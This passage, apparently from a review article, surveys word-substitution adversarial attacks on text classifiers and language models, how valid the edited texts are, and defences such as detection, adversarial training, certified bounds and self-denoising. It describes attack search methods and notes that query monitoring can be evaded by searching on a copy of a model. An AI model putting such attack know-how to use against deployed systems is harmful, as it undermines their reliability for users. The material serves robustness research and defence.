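None of these edits came from a search on individual questions, and the average drop in accuracy can be much smaller than the drop under the most damaging wording of each question. Suppose a model sees 100 questions in five wordings each. It always gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and it gets the other 20 right in four of the five wordings. Its average accuracy is 86%, but a search that finds the bad wording for each of those 20 questions would lower it to 70%.

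Romanou and colleagues measure this kind of instability by splitting the variance of the results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the same question going right in one wording and wrong in another. Their *brittleness score* is the second part as a share of the total. If question $i$ goes right in a share $p_i$ of its wordings and $\bar{p}$ is the average accuracy, the score for one benchmark is

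$$\Pi = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.032/0.120, or about 27%. The two commercial models had scores above 25%, and most of the open models had scores around 50%. The example suggests that with scores of this size, a search could do far more damage than the average edit. But Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so the scores for models that answer with some randomness also include chance variation.

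According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study of an older model, Llama 2 70B chat, found a 45.48-point difference between the best and worst prompt wordings. The model scored 9.38% with the worst.

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no test of greedy word-level search on a model released that year. Some 2026 papers use older models. *How Perturbations Propagate*, for example, includes WordNet synonyms among its edits but tests GPT-2, from 2019, and small versions of Qwen2.5, from 2024. Romanou and colleagues ran a few of their fixed edits, but not a search, on a Mistral model described in a 2026 paper and found a similar pattern of sensitivity.

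The performance drops measured in 2023 can't fill this gap. The largest came from Vicuna and Llama 2, which seem to have had trouble following any altered instruction, and the prompts that worked against them transferred poorly even to other models of the time. Hosted models also change without being renamed, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledged for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Current models also often reason at length before answering, while most of these tests asked for an immediate label or letter. Reasoning gives a model a chance to recover from an odd word, but the benefit was small in the one direct measurement, by Romanou and colleagues. Typos, extra spaces and deleted stop words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. Reasoning also makes a search harder to run, because the probability of the final answer depends on the preceding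 reasoning, which can differ from run to run.

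## Whether the edited text keeps its meaning

An attack program counts a success when the target model's answer changes, but the new answer is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, give the example of a review that ranks a film among an actor's "best screen work". If the search replaces "best" with "top", the review is still positive, and a classifier that now answers "negative" is wrong. If it replaces "best" with "worst", "negative" is the right answer. The program counts both as successes, so a model's score can drop even when its new answer is correct.

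### Four questions about an edited text

Asking whether an edit is acceptable can mean asking any of four questions, and an edit can pass one and fail another. Most of the examples below are Morris and colleagues' alterations of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Question | An edit that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text mean the same? | "summer's" → "winter's" | The comparison is a different one |
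| Is the correct label the same? | "why" → "wherefore", in a task that separates Modern from Early Modern English | The words are synonyms, but the right answer changes |
| Is it grammatical? | "compare" → "compares" | The verb form is wrong |
| Would a reader overlook the edit? | "Shall I" → "Am I gonna" | Shakespeare never used "gonna" |

An edited prompt counts as adversarial only if its correct label stays the same. Preserved meaning is used as a proxy for this, and it is a rather strict one for sentiment analysis, since changing a number in a film review may not change whether the review is positive. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem, however, would usually change the answer. Evidence that edited film reviews keep their labels is therefore weak evidence about edited exam questions or instructions.

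### The evaluations in the TextFooler and PWWS papers

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 short film reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool an LSTM, and 100 SNLI sentence pairs edited to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task. They rated grammar from 1 to 5 on a shuffled mix of original and edited texts, and the average fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 on the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. They also labeled the texts in the mix, and the labels for the original and edited versions agreed in 92% of cases on the reviews and 85% on SNLI. Finally, they compared each edited text with its original and called it similar (scored as 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The scores averaged 0.91 on the reviews and 0.86 on SNLI.

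Ren and colleagues used six crowd workers and three groups of texts, each with 100 originals and 100 versions edited by PWWS. The workers classified each text and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

| Data and model | Model accuracy, original → edited | Human accuracy, original → edited | "Machine-modified" rating, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 99% → 22% | 98% → 93% | 1.80 → 2.50 |
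| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 86% → 12% | 93% → 88% | 1.70 → 2.08 |
| AG's News, character-CNN | 81% → 69% | 63.9% → 58.0% | 2.62 → 2.89 |

The IMDB rows are good evidence that the edits mostly preserved the labels. PWWS changes under 4% of the words in these long reviews, and the rest of the text still shows what the reviewer thought. The news row is much weaker evidence, because the workers classified the original articles less accurately than the model did, and most of the edited articles hadn't fooled the model.

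Ren and colleagues conclude that the edits keep the meaning, but they never asked the workers about meaning. They infer it from the ratings of machine modification, which measure whether a reader notices something odd. Replacing "best" with "worst" would reverse the meaning and still look natural.

### Later studies that asked about meaning

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one beside its original to ten crowd workers, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of a genetic attack averaged 2.70.

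The edits also increased the number of grammar errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's, according to a grammar checker. Workers asked whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the edited reviews and 19% of the unedited ones as altered.

With the strict filters that Morris and colleagues chose from human ratings, the averages rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets, while success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MultiNLI. These low rates probably understate how often a valid edit exists, because strict thresholds also remove good substitutes.

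In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had workers rate single substitutions instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, ten workers rated 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement without context. Five workers rated each of another 100 pairs inside an 11-word fragment. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

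| Attack | Average rating, word alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A successful attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every substitution is valid, and estimate the valid share as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i},$$

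where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ the share of substitutions that pass. With $q = 0.24$, a text with one edit has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two edits about 6%, and a text with three just over 1%. The estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. By this count, between 96% and 99% of the successes are invalid.

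The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is if anything too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But good and bad substitutions may cluster in different texts, which would make the estimate too low. Suppose each text has three edits, and half the texts contain only good substitutions and half only bad ones. Then $q$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 12.5%, although half the texts are valid. The 96% to 99% figure also counts a text as failing if any one edit changes the meaning, though many of those texts may still have had the same correct label.

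Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked substitutions using WordNet rather than human raters. They took 4,140 news texts that BERT misclassified after PWWS had replaced a total of 26,600 words, and used a program to identify the sense of each original word. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in that sense. Another 75% matched a different sense of the word, and about 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

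This agrees with the ratings from Hauser and colleagues, in which PWWS's scores fell more than any other attack's when the raters saw the context. The 75% is approximate because the program that assigns senses makes mistakes, and a synonym from a neighbouring sense may still preserve the meaning.

Chiang and Lee also examined lists of 30 candidates from other sources. Counter-fitted vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms per list in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one, while BERT with the word hidden supplied 0.08 and 0.36. They treat nearly all the other candidates as invalid, which is too harsh because WordNet lists too few synonyms for any list of 30 to score well on this measure. BERT's lists also contained an average of 0.06 antonyms each, so a search that goes through dozens of lists will probably encounter some.

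In two further studies, people judged edited texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) examined the validity and naturalness of word-based attacks. Wang and colleagues evaluated LLM-Attack for the same two qualities, asking two judges to label each text and say whether a computer had altered it. The judges' labels matched the correct one for 90.2% of the originals, 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 92 judgements, or two for each of 46 texts, so the test was small. Even for the unedited texts, about one label in ten did not match the correct one.

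### Why the early and late studies disagree

Morris and colleagues had workers rate how well short film reviews kept their meaning after TextFooler edited them. The average rating was 3.37, which is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues had reported 0.91 for similarity on the same kind of review, although with a different target model. Most of the gap comes from the wording of the question. Jin and colleagues asked whether two texts were similar, and texts that share nearly all their words look similar. Morris and colleagues warn against this wording for that reason.

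Workers can misunderstand even a direct question about meaning. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues found that many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as a pair that preserves meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. They added a note explaining the task and included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless workers.

The studies also differed in how much text they showed people. Someone reading a whole review can work out its verdict from the unchanged words and may never look closely at the edited ones, while a rater shown a highlighted word in a short fragment can judge only from that fragment. The standards for passing were different too, since the early papers reported averages and Hauser and colleagues required every edit to pass.

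The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions because the studies measured different things. For example, PWWS can replace "story" with "level" in a long film review, which damages the sentence but leaves the reviewer's verdict obvious. Ren and colleagues would count this as a correct human label, while Hauser and colleagues would count it as an invalid substitution. The early studies support the claim that most edited reviews keep their label, but not the claims that the edits preserve meaning or go unnoticed. The later studies give strong evidence against both of those claims.

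### How similarity scores miss a reversed meaning

The sentence-similarity filter can let a reversed meaning through because most of the words haven't changed. A crude model shows how much this matters. Suppose an encoder adds up the vectors of $n$ words, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the search replaces one word with another whose vector has cosine $c$ with the original, and the new vector is also at right angles to the rest, the cosine between the two sentences is

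$$1 - \frac{1-c}{n}.$$

TextFooler compares a window of up to 15 words around the edit. In a window of $n = 15$ words, replacing one word with an unrelated word ($c = 0$) gives a score of 0.933, above TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. Antonyms may have similar vectors, and at $c = 0.7$ the score is 0.98, as high as the strict threshold that Morris and colleagues chose.

The formula is only approximate because real encoders also use word order and context, but the measurements fit it well. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2, yet human raters liked BAE's substitutions less. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, five attacks had average BERTScores between 94.7 and 96.0 out of 100, but people judged 12% to 56% of the successes valid, depending on the attack.

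Hauser and colleagues found that raters were much more likely to accept a substitution when its word or sentence similarity score was high. But it is hard to find a threshold that removes the bad edits and keeps the good ones. Grammar checkers also let bad edits through. Chiang and Lee found that the usual one misses most wrong verb forms, so some new grammatical errors probably remained when Morris and colleagues reported none after filtering with it.

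### Language models as judges

Since people can't judge every candidate during a search, Zhou and colleagues used a language model. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack on five datasets and gave GPT-4 about 13,000 pairs of original and edited texts, with the changed words marked. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of each pair and scored the match in meaning from 1 to 5. For example, it gave a 1 when "little enthusiasm" became "much enthusiasm" and explained that the sentiment had reversed. Zhou and colleagues then trained TinyLlama, a small 1.1-billion-parameter model, to produce the same kind of analysis and score.

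A tester can use the small model, called AVLLM, to discard invalid texts after an attack or to reject candidates during the search, before the target model's answer counts. The table gives averages for four attacks on short film reviews, where GPT-4 judged which successes were valid.

| Filter | Success rate | Valid success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's own | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
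| Sentence encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 8.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

A strict sentence-encoder threshold removes most invalid texts, but also nearly all the valid ones. AVLLM with a threshold of 3 raises the valid success rate from 25.6% to 37.8%, but takes about 12 times as long to run.

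The comparison favours AVLLM somewhat, because it learned from GPT-4's scores and GPT-4 then graded the results. Agreement with human judges is the better test. AVLLM matched their scores exactly in 86% of cases and GPT-4 in 72%, and both were within one point in 99%. One point can still matter on a five-point scale, since a 2 and a 3 fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 3. But GPT-4's errors partly cancel out over many texts. Its valid success rates for five attacks differed from the human ones by at most 6.5 percentage points, so it is more reliable for comparing attacks than for approving a single text.

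A search that uses the judge to filter candidates also tends to find the judge's mistakes, because it tries many and keeps whatever passes. Even with a threshold of 3, GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the successes that AVLLM had passed. People should therefore check a sample of the finished texts, especially when the target is a language model, because the judge and target may then make errors on the same words.

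### When a noticeable edit is still a success

One obvious reply to the critics is that an attacker may not care whether anyone notices the edits. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally distributes a PDF and alters it to get past an automatic check. The readers know about the alteration and don't mind, as long as the content is the same. The reply holds whenever the text only has to get past a program or the readers are on the attacker's side.

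Awkward wording is a problem for a student who disguises a plagiarised essay, since a teacher will read it and odd grammar would reveal the disguise. It is also a problem for most robustness testing of language models. A tester who wants to know how a model handles the wording of ordinary users needs sentences that those users might write, and they wouldn't write "gargantuan character interaction". For a benchmark score, the essential requirement is that the correct answer stays the same, so a stilted question can still be acceptable.

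The reply never justifies an edit that reverses the text's meaning, because an attacker who wants a favourable review to reach readers gains nothing if the edited review condemns the film.

### Correcting a success rate

If $A$ is the attack success rate and $v$ the share of successful texts that are valid, the valid success rate is

$$A_{\text{valid}} = A \times v.$$

If an attack succeeds on 60% of texts and half of the edited texts are valid, its valid success rate is 30%. For a model with 90% accuracy before the attack, the usual calculation gives an accuracy of 36% afterwards, and the corrected one, which counts only valid successes, gives 63%. Here $v$ has to be the share of whole texts that are valid, not the share of individual word changes.

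Zhou and colleagues had people judge the successes of five attacks, which gives the following corrections.

| Attack | Success rate | Share judged valid | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 12% | 11.7% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 18% | 17.8% |
| Genetic attack | 94.3% | 31% | 28.8% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 33% | 29.0% |
| A2T, an attack with four filters | 80.1% | 56% | 45.2% |

Ranking the attacks by valid success rate reverses their order. The attack with the highest success rate has the lowest valid success rate, because most of its successes come from edits that should have been excluded.

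The share $v$ comes from a sample, so the valid success rate has a margin of error. If judges accept 50 of 100 successful texts, the 95% interval for $v$ runs from about 40% to 60%, and the valid success rate in the example lies between roughly 24% and 36%.

The question judges are asked and the pass mark can affect the corrected success rate far more than sampling does. When TextFooler attacked BERT on short film reviews, 93.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rate drops to 50.3% if successes must also score at least 2 out of 5 from AVLLM, and to 16.0% if they must score at least 3. Jin and colleagues' figures for an LSTM on the same kind of review imply a success rate of about 96%, which falls to about 88% when corrected with their 92% agreement on labels. A corrected rate should be reported with what the judges were asked and which answers counted as valid.

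The correction also tends to underestimate how many texts have a valid adversarial version. An ordinary search stops at the first edit that fools the model, even if that edit is invalid, so it can miss a valid one. Filtering out invalid edits during the search lets it continue past them, which is probably why AVLLM raised the valid success rate in the earlier comparison. The corrected rate therefore fairly describes the attack, but is closer to a lower limit on the model's weakness to valid edits.

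## Defences against word substitution

After the correction for invalid edits, some adversarial prompts remain that a reader would answer correctly but the model does not. A developer can try to detect these prompts, train the model on them, rewrite the input before it reaches the model, or prove that no permitted edit changes the answer. All of these defences reduce accuracy on ordinary text, require extra computation, or do both. The reported gains also depend heavily on whether the search accounted for the defence.

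### Detecting edited texts

Word-substitution attacks often put in a rarer word than the original, such as "gargantuan" for "great". A simple detector therefore replaces each rare word with a common synonym and compares the model's output for the two versions. If $r(x)$ is the text after these replacements and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to $x$, the detector flags the text when

$$F_{\hat{y}}(x) - F_{\hat{y}}(r(x)) > \tau.$$

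The replacements should make little difference in an ordinary text, but in an attacked text they may undo an edit. Undoing one edit is often enough to change the label back, because most searches stop as soon as the label flips. The developer sets the threshold $\tau$ using unedited texts to keep false alarms rare. The check requires one extra model call per text.

Fluent synonyms pass this test. "Picture", for example, is about as common as "film", so the detector does not catch it. A detector that looks for improbable words also misses substitutes from a language model, because the model picks words that fit the sentence. A spelling check, which Ren and colleagues suggest for character edits, does not catch correctly spelled synonyms. The LLM-Attack study found that people often miss such edits too.

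False alarms are also a problem for detectors when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary texts. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms are wrong.

The operator of a hosted model can monitor queries for signs of a search instead of checking the finished text. A ranked greedy search sends hundreds of nearly identical texts from one account, and Enhos and colleagues point to monitoring systems that flag such patterns. This works even when the substitutes read naturally, but it is less likely to catch Enhos and colleagues' own attack, which makes few calls per review, or a search that runs on a copy of the model.

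### Training on attacked texts

Training on attacked texts aims to make the model itself less sensitive to substitutions. Ren and colleagues used PWWS to turn reviews from the IMDB training set into 4,000 adversarial texts, then trained their word-CNN on the ordinary reviews plus a growing number of the edited ones. Accuracy rose on unedited test reviews, and it kept improving on texts edited by PWWS and other attacks as they added more examples.

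They give these results only as a graph and don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained network. If they reused texts that had fooled the old network, the test was easy, because it didn't include a new search for the weaknesses that remained.

Random edits take less computation to generate but cover few of the possible texts. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each text to the training set. Accuracy under a genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2% for a CNN on IMDB, and from 40.5% to 68.5% for a simpler model on SNLI. The typical IMDB review, which is much longer than an SNLI sentence, had about $10^{31}$ permitted versions, so a few random copies miss nearly all the damaging combinations. Even using up to 64 copies per review didn't make the IMDB model highly robust.

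Running a search during training would find more damaging texts, but a slow attack takes too long. The genetic attack needed over three hours for 1,000 reviews, so attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take more than three days. The developer also has to repeat the attack as the model changes. Faster attacks make this practical but may leave the model vulnerable to more thorough ones. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work on character edits in which models trained against a fast attack still failed under a slower, more thorough one.

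The gain from training on adversarial texts can also be small. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias datasets in turn, with adversarial texts as 10% of the training data. With these texts, the A2T attack's success rate at the end of training was 26.4% rather than 33.1% on gender bias and 28.2% rather than 29.7% on political bias, but on hate speech it was higher, at 25.3% rather than 21.6%. Turbal and colleagues conclude that robustness improved, especially on the first dataset, but the first dataset was hate speech, where the attack succeeded more often. Their other experiments suggest that ordinary training choices matter at least as much, since first training BERT on a related dataset raised the average attack success rate on gender bias from 43.6% to 55.8%.

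### The 2025 defence benchmark

Some training methods, such as PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, avoid the search for words by shifting the embeddings a small distance in the direction that increases the model's error. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared them with methods that only discourage overconfidence. One of these, label smoothing, trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct answer. Another, TTSO, divides the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 during training, and TTSO++ adjusts that temperature for each text.

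The benchmark ran the attacks on each defended model instead of using ready-made texts. TextBugger combines word and character edits. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2, but the training times are for RoBERTa, a similar model, and are relative to ordinary training.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 1.0 |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.3 |
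| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 4.2 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 1.1 |

Shifting the embeddings hardly helped against TextFooler, probably because a small shift doesn't closely resemble replacing a word. The temperature methods did far better and added little training time. Their advantage was much smaller on SIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. There, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% without a defence, 59.2% with TTSO, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with TTSO++.

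TTSO++ sets the temperature to $T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, almost the same as TTSO's fixed 10. Wang and Lin credit the adjustment for TTSO++'s higher scores, but a change this small seems unlikely to explain them, and some of the difference may come from chance in training.

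### Normalising the input

If all synonyms shared one embedding, swapping one for another could not change the model's answer. A program could group each word with its permitted substitutes and give each group a single embedding, but the group must also include the substitutes' own substitutes. If "good" may become "decent" and "decent" may become "passable", all three must share an embedding, although "good" and "passable" differ in meaning.

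Jia and colleagues calculated that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this merging would put 19,122 into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier could then no longer tell praise from criticism. Most of the remaining words (24,389) had no neighbours, so merging would leave them unchanged.

Enhos and colleagues avoid merging by changing back only suspicious words. Their defence reverses the dictionary of damaging substitutions used in their attack. It corrects spelling, looks for words that an attacker might have put in and creates versions of the text with the likely originals restored. The model classifies these versions and the text as received, and the defence takes the majority answer. In a tie, it chooses the opposite of the model's first answer. Building the dictionary takes under an hour on one high-end graphics processor, and each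 suspicious text needs several model calls.

The tests used BERT on IMDB reviews that existing attacks had edited. The table gives accuracy on unedited reviews and the F1 score on edited ones. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive reviews found. InfoBERT and FreeLB change how the model is trained, while RDE and FGWS use statistical signs to detect attacks.

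| Defence | Unedited accuracy | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | 87.3% | 71.7 | 63.1 | 81.0 |
| FreeLB | 89.9% | 77.3 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| RDE | 88.0% | 88.8 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| FGWS | 90.2% | 82.3 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Reversing substitutions | 91.9% | 88.4 | 92.4 | 97.4 |

The defence did best on TextFooler's texts, as expected, because a version of TextFooler generated the dictionary. It reversed only 22.1% of the edits, compared with 68.9% for FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones. However, 78.7% of the defence's reversals restored the exact original word, compared with 42.0% for FGWS. Overall, FGWS therefore recovered more of the original words, about 29% of those changed compared with 17%. The defence can achieve high F1 scores without reconstructing the text because it mostly needs to undo one or two important edits.

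### Interval bounds over every allowed edit

None of these defences can rule out a successful edit that the tests missed. A *certified defence* proves for a particular text that no combination of permitted substitutions changes the model's answer. Jia and colleagues use *interval bound propagation* to prove this without checking each combination. The method computes the range of values that every number inside the network could take.

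It begins with the embeddings. If $S_i$ contains the $i$-th word and its permitted substitutes, and $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of $w$, that number must lie between

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j \quad \text{and} \quad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j.$$

The program then carries these limits through the network. For a weighted sum, it finds the lowest possible result by using the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative. To find the highest, it swaps the limits. If an activation function never decreases, the program applies it to both limits. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case at the output, the program certifies the text.

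Suppose a model subtracts the second number of each word's embedding from the first, adds up the results and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. "Gripping" has the embedding (2.0, 0.9) and "engrossing" has (1.6, 0.5), so each contributes 1.1. Across the two words, the first number ranges from 1.6 to 2.0 and the second from 0.5 to 0.9. The program therefore uses a range for the contribution from $1.6 - 0.9 = 0.7$ to $2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$. If the other words together contribute at least −0.5, the total is at least $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, and the program certifies the review as positive.

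If the other words could contribute as little as −0.9, the lower limit would be −0.2 and the certificate would fail. But the worst real version would still score 0.2, because no permitted word has the embedding (1.6, 0.9). So a failed certificate doesn't prove that an adversarial version exists.

Such slack grows from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues train the network to keep the ranges narrow. Training minimises

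$$(1-\kappa)\,\text{loss}(x) + \kappa\,\text{loss}_{\text{upper}}(x),$$

where $\text{loss}_{\text{upper}}$ is the upper limit on the training loss over all permitted edits and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The network also learns to rearrange the word embeddings so that the ranges fit the permitted words more tightly. Without that step, the CNN never had more than 52.2% certified accuracy, meaning the share of texts with a certificate for the correct answer.

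With certified training, the CNN had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy on the permitted edits lies between these two figures. For the CNN trained on random edits, the corresponding range is 0.3% to 35.2%, which is too wide to be a useful measure of its robustness. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds.

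*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses a similar method for character and synonym substitutions. Neither approach extends easily to large models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too wide to be useful for BERT.

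### Randomised smoothing over synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, need only the model's answers, so their method works with any classifier. They replace each word of a text at random with a word from its *perturbation set*, a list of up to 100 related words that includes the original. They classify many such copies and return the most common answer. The score of class $c$ is its share of the votes,

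$$g(X, c) = \Pr\big[f(Z) = c\big],$$

where $Z$ is a random copy of the text $X$. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' perturbation sets largely overlap, so the random copies remain much the same.

The overlap determines how far the votes can shift. Let $P_i$ be the perturbation set of the original word at an edited position and $P'_i$ that of its synonym, with equally many words in each. Their overlap is

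$$q_i = \frac{|P_i \cap P'_i|}{|P_i|}.$$

Imagine drawing a copy of the original text and a copy of the edited one together. With probability $q_i$, the word drawn from $P_i$ is also in $P'_i$. Every shared word is equally likely in both sets, so the same draw can serve for both copies. When this happens at all $R$ edited positions, the two copies are identical and the model gives the same answer. The probability of that is the product of the overlaps, so for every class

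$$\big|g(X', c) - g(X, c)\big| \le 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{R} q_i.$$

For two edited words with an overlap of 0.9 each, the copies match with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the votes can shift by at most 0.19. In the worst case, the correct class loses 0.19 and its closest competitor gains 0.19, so the answer is safe if the original gap is more than 0.38. In a two-class model, the correct class therefore needs more than 69% of the votes.

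The attacker chooses which words to edit, so the certificate has to use the positions and synonyms with the smallest overlap. If every overlap is 0.9, certifying against six edits requires a gap of 0.937, and seven would require an impossible gap of more than 1. Ye and colleagues can still certify long reviews when the attacker may change every word, because they build the perturbation sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain links fewer than 100 words, they all share one set, so their overlap is exactly 1 and swapping them doesn't affect the votes.

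The program can only estimate the votes, so a certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. With 1,000 copies, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds a margin of about 0.05. In the two-word example, the correct class would need about 74% of the sampled votes. Certifying one text takes 1,000 model calls.

With smoothing, BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. An ordinary BERT model's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under TextFooler. On Amazon reviews, a harder task, the smoothed CNN reached 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the interval method.

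The size of the perturbation sets determines how much ordinary accuracy falls. For the CNN on IMDB, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% ordinary accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, while sets of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. Larger sets overlap more, but their replacement words are less closely related to the originals. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* describes a case in which SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. *Text-CRS* (2023) chooses closer synonyms more often instead of choosing all synonyms with equal probability.

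### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the synonym list it assumes, so it no longer applies if an attacker uses a word outside that list. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight neighbours per word, filtered by a language model, while TextFooler can consider 50. If the list wrongly allows "good" to become "bad", a certified classifier must give the same answer to both versions of a review, and one of those answers may be wrong.

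Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because test conditions differ. The interval method of Jia and colleagues scored 74.2% on IMDB in their own tests and 79.74% in tests by Ye and colleagues, who used a different substitution list. The 2022 paper on causal intervention reports 76.45% on IMDB as the best result in its comparison, although SAFER had already reached 87.35% under its original conditions.

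### Defences for language models

Wang and Lin left large language models out of their benchmark because the two they tried, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, classified unedited texts less accurately than BERT-sized models. Agrawal and colleagues tested defences on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 using edited instructions, and measured the damage from the edits as a performance drop rate (PDR).

Their main method is *self-denoising*, in which the language model rewrites the instruction before using it. The model receives three example pairs of edited and original instructions, a request to restore the new instruction, and a list of words to leave unchanged, such as the class names. The iterative version repeats this until the text stops changing, up to five times. Another version first fine-tunes the model on 2,882 pairs of edited and original texts.

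They compared it with three other methods. Instruction ensembling writes five versions of the instruction and takes a majority vote. Representation alignment trains the model to process edited and original instructions in nearly the same way internally. Perplexity smoothing replaces up to ten important words with ones that make the instruction more probable according to GPT-2.

| Defence | PDR, TextFooler | PDR, character edits | Accuracy, unedited instructions |
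|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| Instruction ensembling | 13.0% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 80.0% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 12.5% | 1.5% | 80.0% |
| Iterative, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 3.0% | 79.1% |

Simple self-denoising removed about four fifths of the damage from character edits but only a quarter of the damage from synonyms. A misspelling usually reveals the original word, but "estimating the emotion" is already correct English, so the model has less reason to restore "evaluate the sentiment". Perplexity smoothing increased the damage. It changes the words that seem most important, and a more probable instruction can describe a different task.

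Fine-tuning worked best on synonyms, but its training data included texts edited by TextFooler. The test used other datasets, so memorised answers can't explain the result, but the gain may not carry over to other word-level attacks.

Self-denoising is also cheap, because the model only needs to rewrite an instruction once, however many items follow. Ensembling runs every item five times.

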